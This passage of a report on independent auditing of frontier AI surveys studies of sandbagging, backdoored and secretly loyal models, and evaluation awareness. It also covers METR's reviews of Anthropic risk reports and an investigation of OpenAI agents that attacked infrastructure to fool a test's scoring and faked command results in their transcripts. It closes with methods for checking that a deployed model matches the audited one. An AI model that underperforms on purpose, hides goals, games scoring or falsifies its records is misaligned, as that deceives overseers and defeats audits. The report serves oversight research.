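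That distinction hardly matters for the developer with the threshold of 25, because an auditor who wants to know what the model can do needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend such training to remove sandbagging, but they regard detecting it as unsolved. They caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms. They also note that ten models (five of them from a practice round) and one blue team are too few to give a reliable success rate.

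Sheshadri and colleagues got a larger sample by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

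With an ordinary chat connection, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model fragments of plain text to continue outside the usual chat format, and a second AI model supplied a wide variety of these fragments. Two similar tools, one that wrote the beginning of the model's answer and one that made the model write the user's next message, reached 51.6% and 53.2%. The second AI model was essential, because the agent did no better than with chat when it had to invent its own inputs for the same three techniques.

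Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. Overall, steering a model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

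This result is serious evidence against the idea that deeper access is always better, but its scope is limited. The agent could not fine-tune the models, and fine-tuning was the most useful technique in the sandbagging game. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. In one case, a tool for reading internals showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent did not make the connection. The best-performing tools also need an interface that accepts unformatted text or lets the auditor start the model's reply, so a chat window would not have been enough. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

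Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew but kept the access black-box. They trained small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved normally. The models gave this encouragement in about 70% of test conversations with such users.

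Five standard black-box techniques detected the model's favouritism towards a politician in none of the answers when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditor had the politician's name, the best combination of technique and model detected it in 17% of answers. Each combination was tested on only 30 answers, and by the 3/*n* rule, zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The study did not test white-box techniques, so it cannot show whether deeper access to the model would have done better. Access to the training data did help, because an AI monitor that read the data could pick out the poisoned examples.

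In all these studies, researchers implanted the flaw. A flaw that arises in ordinary training might be easier to find, for instance because it shows up in the model's written reasoning, or harder to find, because it is spread more widely through the network.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that does so may behave better than it would with real users, creating a false negative that more queries of the same kind will not correct. Some models have remarked in their chain of thought that a situation looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among them.

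Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether remarks about being tested affect its behavior. Removing these remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In other runs, inserting them lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved worse when its reasoning did not mention a test, as one would expect if ordinary tests make it look better behaved than it is.

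Models may also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. Anthropic looked for this in its Mythos Preview model by examining activations. Apollo reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to being tested in that model and in Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

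Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested, and that they need white-box access to assess loss-of-control risks. This should include at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer steers its model to believe that a test scenario is real, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. They should also get whatever other access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that an alternative works as well.

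The o3 experiment is good evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence that auditors need access to activations. Only Anthropic's experiments needed access to the model's internals. Editing a chain of thought, as the o3 experiment did, requires an interface that lets the auditor write into the reasoning, and a developer could offer one without exposing anything inside the network.

Methods for reading internals are also unreliable. In the sandbagging game, deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, and relying on them would have somewhat improved predictions. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to use them. Apollo argues that a signal is harder to train out of the activations than out of the output. That may be true of ordinary training, but in earlier work cited by Taylor and colleagues, researchers trained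 models to evade such detectors. Taylor and colleagues banned this technique from their game. The 6.5% figure can't be verified either, because nobody knows how often Mythos Preview recognised a test. Steering also changes the model, so some of the bad behaviour that follows may come from the change, as the false confessions in AuditBench illustrate.

White-box results are not yet good enough to certify that a model is free of hidden motives. They can still give an auditor a reason to look closer, and the methods are unlikely to mature if only developers can try them on the most capable models. Apollo's demand for equal access is the strongest part of its case, because when a developer's safety claim rests on a steering experiment, an outsider who cannot repeat the experiment has to trust the developer's account.

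### When querying is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives practical reasons for starting with black-box tests. They cost less and need less technical skill than the alternatives. The same test works on models with quite different designs, so an auditor can compare companies and repeat the test after every update. Training data and code are no substitute for these tests, since the same data or code could have produced many different models.

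The paper also treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which helps show when querying is enough. Call the model *f* and define a measure *g* so that the model complies with a requirement if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For some requirements, *g* is an average. For example, a rule might forbid a hiring model from selecting one group more often than another by more than a margin *η*. Then *g*(*f*) is the difference between the two selection rates minus *η*. An auditor can estimate this from a random sample of cases, and a thousand cases per group give each rate to within about three percentage points. For other requirements, *g* is a maximum, such as the greatest harm that any input in a set *S* can cause, minus *η*. A single input that causes more harm than *η* disproves compliance, but proving compliance by querying alone would require trying every input in *S*, which is impossible for a language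 model.

Many safety claims are about the worst case, such as "the safeguards cannot be bypassed" or "the model gives no meaningful help to an attacker". Querying can refute such claims with little effort but cannot confirm them. White-box access gives the auditor stronger ways to search for a counterexample, but it doesn't make the claims certain either.

The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to grant access. If an auditor presumes that a model complies unless it finds evidence to the contrary, an unsuccessful search doesn't change that conclusion, so the developer gains nothing by allowing a better search. Presuming noncompliance instead gives the developer a reason to allow more access to the model.

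Black-box access is therefore enough to show that a safeguard fails, to measure how often a product gives typical users bad answers, or to compare two versions on the same tasks. If a model might change its behaviour when it recognises a test, the measurement is reliable only to the extent that the test looks like ordinary use. An auditor with a helpful-only version, the developer's harness and enough queries could confirm that version's score on the cyber tasks without seeing its activations. To judge whether the model could reach 25 with better preparation, the auditor would also need to fine-tune it. The auditor should start with correct solutions to a few of the tasks the model failed, and leave those tasks out of the new score.

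## Access to records, internal results and staff

An auditor can query a model for months without learning whether the developer dropped an unfavourable result, what it trained the model on, or whether its managers followed their own release rule. Querying one model also reveals nothing about others that run only inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic's internal data that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

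An auditor needs records and conversations with staff to answer such questions, but the developer produces this evidence and usually decides which parts to hand over.

### What each kind of record can show

An auditor with access to the training data can check a developer's claim that it removed papers on dangerous pathogens or kept the test tasks out. Nobody can read trillions of words, so the developer may offer a sample or a description of its filters. A sample from well-filtered sources will look clean even if the developer missed another source entirely. It is safer for the auditor to choose the search terms and run them over the whole dataset, on the developer's computers if necessary.

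Records of training changes matter when a safety argument depends on how the developer trained the model. For example, developers read a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for writing such intentions down may have learned only to leave them out. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Claude Opus 4 had not received this kind of training. Anthropic first responded with a company attestation (a formal statement by the developer that something is true) that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR does not suggest that the first answer was dishonest.

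Internal test results show whether a published score is typical of the company's results. For the developer that published a score of 20 on its cyber tasks, they would include the unreported run that scored 27. A developer can still share only its final results, and the tests themselves may be faulty. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

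A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The auditor can check whether the conclusion follows and identify which steps most need independent evidence. Because the developer writes the argument, the developer can leave out a danger or make claims too vague to be proved wrong. Anthropic's risk reports are arguments of this kind. The report on Opus 4.6 considers eight ways sabotage by the model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR objected that the report made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

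Decision records, such as minutes, approvals and dated versions of a threshold, show whether managers followed the release rule. An auditor would want to check that the company set the threshold at 25 before the test, and that whoever approved the release had seen every score. Minutes can be misleading if the managers had already decided in a chat and held the meeting only as a formality.

Auditors can use incident records to check the claim that nothing went wrong in use, but an empty log may only mean that nobody was monitoring for incidents. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of activity in its coding tool, Claude Code. METR recommended raising this towards 100%.

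Compute accounts record how many chips a company had and what it used them for, so they can help auditors check claims about which models exist and how big they are. In 2025 METR received Anthropic's estimates of the increase in "effective compute" between models. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR could not directly verify the estimates. A developer could also mislabel a training run as miscellaneous research, or leave rented chips out of the accounts.

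Internal messages show what staff believed at the time, including doubts left out of reports. They are harder to fake than a report because people mostly write them without an auditor in mind. However, a developer that searches its own messages can choose terms that miss the unfavorable ones.

In interviews, staff can explain records that an outsider wouldn't understand, but they may have rehearsed their answers or worry about their jobs. In the 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, so that they couldn't repeat those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person is unlikely to know enough to check the whole list.

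### Guarding against selection

Auditors can guard against selective disclosure by choosing the sample themselves. Random sampling works well when omissions are widespread. If 5% of transcripts contain something the developer would rather hide, an auditor who draws 59 at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one such transcript. But if the developer wants to hide a single run out of 400, a random sample of 40 will miss it nine times out of ten.

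To find a single run, the auditor needs a complete list of runs, preferably one that the testing team did not compile. The software that assigns work to a company's chips normally logs each job. The auditor can ask for a list of every job that opened the hazardous task set and compare the number of jobs with the number of results it received. If there were three jobs and only one result, the developer has to explain the other two.

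The same idea applies to compute. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares 4.5 million for training its new model, 1.5 million for serving customers and 0.4 million for repairs. That leaves 0.8 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,100 chips all month, and the auditor should ask how they were used. The total has to come from a source outside the research team, such as cloud invoices or electricity bills, because the team could otherwise leave the same chips out of both the total and the declared uses. This check can expose a large undeclared training run but not a small one. Fine-tuning a model on 64 chips for two days takes about 3,000 chip-hours, too few to show up in figures rounded to the nearest 100,000.

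Sometimes only staff know what information an auditor is missing. A protected channel lets them contact the auditor without going through their employer, and the employer promises not to identify or punish anyone who uses it. In 2025, METR took a weaker approach. It asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's answers so they could spot any false ones, and it asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risk. That answer can only cover complaints that employees were willing to make to Anthropic, and an auditor that ran its own channel might hear others.

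An auditor who is refused access usually knows too little to infer that the withheld record would have hurt the developer, as courts sometimes do when a party withholds a document. A developer may have honest reasons for keeping a list of its jobs secret. But the auditor can offer to read the list on the developer's premises and, if the developer still refuses, report that it could not verify the claim and why, which gives the developer something to lose by refusing.

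For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of its private information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether any others took part and withdrew. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. As long as access is voluntary, an auditor who insists on publishing refusals may get fewer invitations. The developer would therefore need to agree to the publication of refusals before the work starts.

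### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed at least four of Anthropic's arguments that the risk from its models is low.

| Subject and date of review | What METR saw beyond the public text | What Anthropic kept from the public | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one interview | Details of data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Risk very low; three significant and nine minor issues |
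| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February 2026 report, reviewed in May | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, some internal monitoring results | No marked passages, but much of the underlying evidence | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate to show it |
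| Automated research, August 2026 report, reviewed by November | Private version of the report and other internal data | Material behind METR's more detailed estimates | Public version understated the acceleration |

In the first two reviews, METR also assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. In 2025 it confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact. METR also asked for a summary of one redacted point that its own conclusion depended on. Anthropic then added to the public report that METR had seen its estimate of the increase in effective compute, but did not include the figure.

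Access to the details mattered most in the May 2026 review. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could. It disclosed in its system card that three had at first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then counted them all as negative. METR (2026) learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

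METR also obtained the survey questions. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which may also have pushed the result downwards, although the summaries METR saw gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR nonetheless agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor working before release would not have had the evidence from public use. METR added that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic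 had not supplied enough.

In the latest review, METR could compare the public and non-public versions of Anthropic's August report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers who had only the public version could not have discovered this understatement.

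Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could publish in November about the speed of the company's research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as writing that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews, though it did not use it.

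### Checking compliance with a safety framework

In a compliance review, the subject of *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the reviewer compares what people did with what the company had promised. Another team can try to repeat a measurement from a model test, but nobody can rerun a past decision, so the evidence in a compliance review is mostly dated documents and the memories of staff.

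In the invented case, the reviewer would start with the version of the framework that applied on the day of release, then check whether the team tested the model it released, what scores the model got and who approved the release. Suppose the reviewer finds all three runs, with scores of 20, 24 and 27. If the best run counts under the framework, the company has broken its promise to add stronger safeguards at 25. If the average counts, the company has complied, because the average is just under 24. Testing the model again would not settle which score counts.

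Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and two careful reviewers with the same data could disagree about what counts as dramatic. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November findings alongside the framework and thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

A compliance review also can't show that the framework is good, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework or violate a strict one without creating much danger. According to the paper, reviews can be expected to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they also add expense and security risks and could damage the company's reputation. The paper leaves open who should do the review, when, on what evidence, how they should judge compliance, how much to publish and what should follow from the findings. It offers options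 for each, from minimalist to comprehensive.

A developer that controls the timing can choose a convenient moment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk report, but had not done so for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders could test almost nothing after the July 2026 break-in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had closed off access to it by the time investigators arrived. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) therefore relies mainly on records.

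Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

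OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR found that about 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure. About 700 joined an attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

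The investigators compared two sets of records and discovered that the first was incomplete. OpenAI had initially given them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR also had a copy of the agents' message board and drew 100 messages from it at random. Of these, 15 concerned the attack, and only three of those 15 came from agents whose transcripts were in the set. The true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but the result suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

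OpenAI then supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With these, METR estimated that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. METR learned only during this last visit that some agents had successfully faked the results of commands in their own transcripts. The first set came from a sensible keyword search that missed most of the activity, and there is no sign that OpenAI had chosen it to mislead. METR could not have measured the gap without the message board.

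Even a complete set of transcripts might not be accurate, since the agents had tried to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no case in which an agent had erased earlier entries, but could not rule it out.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and relied on the company's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

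OpenAI could also redact the public report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its findings.

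The resulting account of what the agents did is fairly well supported, but it includes little about why they were disposed to do it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

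## Confirming that the audited system is the deployed one

An auditor's evidence applies only to the system the auditor tested. Suppose that a few weeks before release, the auditor tested one checkpoint with one set of instructions, filters and tools, and confirmed that it solves 20 of the 100 hazardous cyber tasks. If customers get a later checkpoint with a web browser attached, that result is for a different system from the one they use.

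### What makes up a system's identity

A deployed system includes the model's weights and the numerical precision at which the servers store them. Providers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. The system also includes the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the settings for randomness and reasoning length, the filters, the tools and their permissions, and the router that selects which model answers a request. The server software and chips can also affect the output.

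A model name does not guarantee that the model, its system prompt or the infrastructure running it will stay the same. Many providers offer dated or numbered versions to signal that the model won't change, but they can still change what the label refers to. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. It announced this in its changelog, but a program that asked for the old name got the new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes this case and two from 2025 in which the name stayed the same. Rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok three times. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16%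 of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Other companies' models often identified themselves as Llama when a system prompt told them they were.

### Mismatches between tested and released models

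In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and released a different version of Maverick to the public. The Decoder (2025) reported that comparisons published by LMArena showed the ranked version giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

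In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model". LMArena also changed its policies. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that the name included the word "Experimental". The label was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the score belonged to a model unavailable for download.

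Safety evaluators often test early versions too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists several cases from developers' documents. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The UK AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

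Testing early checkpoints gives the developer time to fix what the evaluators find, but the fixes change the model. The compilation warns that these checkpoints may differ meaningfully from the released models but does not measure the differences. Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by repeating a small part of their tests on the final version.

### Company attestations, signed lists and hashes

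The weakest check is a company attestation that the audited system and the deployed one are the same. Making somebody responsible for the claim may discourage lying, but that person can still be honestly mistaken. In the weeks before Anthropic noticed the bugs affecting Claude, its staff could have declared in good faith that Claude was working as usual.

A developer can be more specific by digitally signing a list of version identifiers for the weights, system prompt, filters and tools in use on a given date. The auditor can later prove what the developer claimed, because altering the list invalidates the signature. However, the identifiers are still names, which engineers can reuse for different versions.

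A cryptographic hash can identify the exact files that were audited. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and with a sound method nobody has a practical way to find two different files that share one. An auditor can calculate the hash of the weights during the audit and compare it months later with the hash of the weights on the production servers. If the two match, the files are identical. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights. The configuration needs a hash too, but a system prompt may be short enough to guess, so the developer should add random characters to it before calculating the hash.

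A matching hash doesn't prove that a server has loaded the file, or that the file is safe. If the developer calculates both hashes without supervision, the auditor still has to trust the company's attestation. Hashes also can't measure how much two files differ. A quantized copy that behaves almost identically will fail to match, and so will a completely different model.

A hash also cannot link the released model to its helpful-only version, because their weights differ by design. To establish that link, the auditor needs training records showing that both versions came from the same checkpoint.

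### Comparing the outputs of two systems

An auditor can also check what the public service delivers. Looking for identical answers doesn't work, because models choose tokens partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, differences in hardware and software affect the result. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries with the randomness off to commercial services running two small open models, and the output never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies.

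Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared distributions of answers. Applied to an audit, their test would work as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor sends the prompts to the audited system and the public service, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. That makes 250 answers on each side.
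3. The null hypothesis is that both systems give every possible answer with the same probability.
4. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they agree. It then calculates *D*, which is the average agreement within the audited system's answers, plus the average within the public service's answers, minus twice the average between the two. If answers from the same system agree at 12 positions and answers from different systems at 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical systems it should be close to zero.
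5. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a *D* at least as large as the original.
6. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.05, the auditor concludes that the systems differ.

The limit sets the false alarm rate, so at 0.05, about 5% of tests on identical systems will wrongly report a difference. How often the test misses a real difference depends on what changed. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, its median detection rate (power) was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It caught every complete swap between models, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters of swaps for some pairs.

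In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from a particular provider. At a significance level of 0.01, they found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful, fewer than one false alarm would have been expected. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, so these results don't show that any provider was cheating. Each audit cost less than $1.

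### Later tests and what they miss

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some queries to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, Gao's test detected the substitution at barely above its false alarm rate.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the test harder to recognise in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the public service once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, a program scores every answer by how unusual its tokens are for the trusted copy, then ranks the public service's answer among the other 100. If the models are the same, the public service's answers should be spread evenly over the ranks.

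Averaged over all possible shares of diverted traffic, this test's power was at least 0.85 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but only 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit quantization. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, its power was about 0.05, which false alarms alone would produce. Zhu and colleagues also found that Gao's test had failed one provider because the provider's answers lacked a leading space. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

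Their method needs a trusted copy that reveals token probabilities, which outsiders have only for models with published weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep the audited version running so that the auditor could query it. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes comparing whole distributions from comparing individual tokens, which the auditor can do if it also knows the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices.

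*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model changes that is cheap enough to run constantly. The researchers sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. In the laboratory, this could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao's test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the four providers they asked gave details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the test needs.

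The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only text and uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely start of the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, while even a small change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. With 50 earlier samples, the chance of missing a completely broken tie is negligible. False alarms are the bigger problem, because with three new samples, an unchanged model will give the same token every time in 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the results of five prompts and, on live services, counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together's redirection.

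Other researchers have extended these checks to different outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some services display.

For a safety audit, the choice of prompts is at least as important as the statistics. If a developer switched off its filter for hacking requests, the service would still continue Wikipedia passages as before and pass the test. The auditor therefore also has to send requests that the filter should block. It should send them from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognises the auditor can route its requests to the audited version. A pass still cannot rule out a difference on prompts the auditor did not try.

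### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the code it is running inside a secure enclave. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the auditor can check that the server has loaded the audited file. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution, though the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer.

In a test of a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. The slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. The provider would also have to use software that outsiders can inspect, and give them a way to verify the hashes.

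The signed statement covers only the server that produced it. A router could send some customers to another server, and filters or tools may run outside the enclave. Customers' software would need to check the statement on every connection, and the developer would need to include the filters in what the chip measures.

Until developers offer this, an auditor can combine two of the other checks by taking the hashes itself during the audit and comparing outputs through customer accounts after release.

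### How long a finding stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when these no longer hold. For the score of 20, the auditor would have to list the hashes of the weights and configuration, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. The auditor could also set an expiry date, because users may discover better ways to draw out the model's abilities even if the developer changes nothing.

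Which changes matter depends on the finding. For the invented developer, a reasonable set of rules might be:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Capability scores and refusals | Rerun the tasks and the attacks on safeguards |
| Quantization or new server software | Possibly nothing | Compare outputs, and rerun some tasks if they differ |
| New system prompt or filter | Safeguards, but not the helpful-only model's score | Repeat the attacks on safeguards |
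| New tools or a longer time limit | What the finished product can do | Rerun the tasks with the new settings |
| A newly published attack, or a serious incident | Safeguards, even if the system is unchanged | Test the attack, or investigate the cause |

Automated monitoring can detect some of these changes between audits, but frequent tests need a strict alarm threshold. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. In their live monitoring of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A threshold that strict will miss small changes. An alarm can also come from either a new model or the same model running on a new chip, so somebody has to investigate each one.

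### The cost of frequent re-auditing

Developers can object that they update their products faster than anyone can audit them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, according to miclchen. If a company changed its product every two weeks and needed a full evaluation each time, it would never have a valid evaluation of its current product.

Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by having auditors review governance and safety culture periodically, examine major changes such as new releases when they occur, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. An auditor can also design a test so that its result still holds after some later changes. If it tests the helpful-only model with every tool and the longest time limit the company plans to offer, a later change to the filters won't affect the capability result. It can examine how the developer decides which minor updates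 need a new test, and check a random sample of those decisions.

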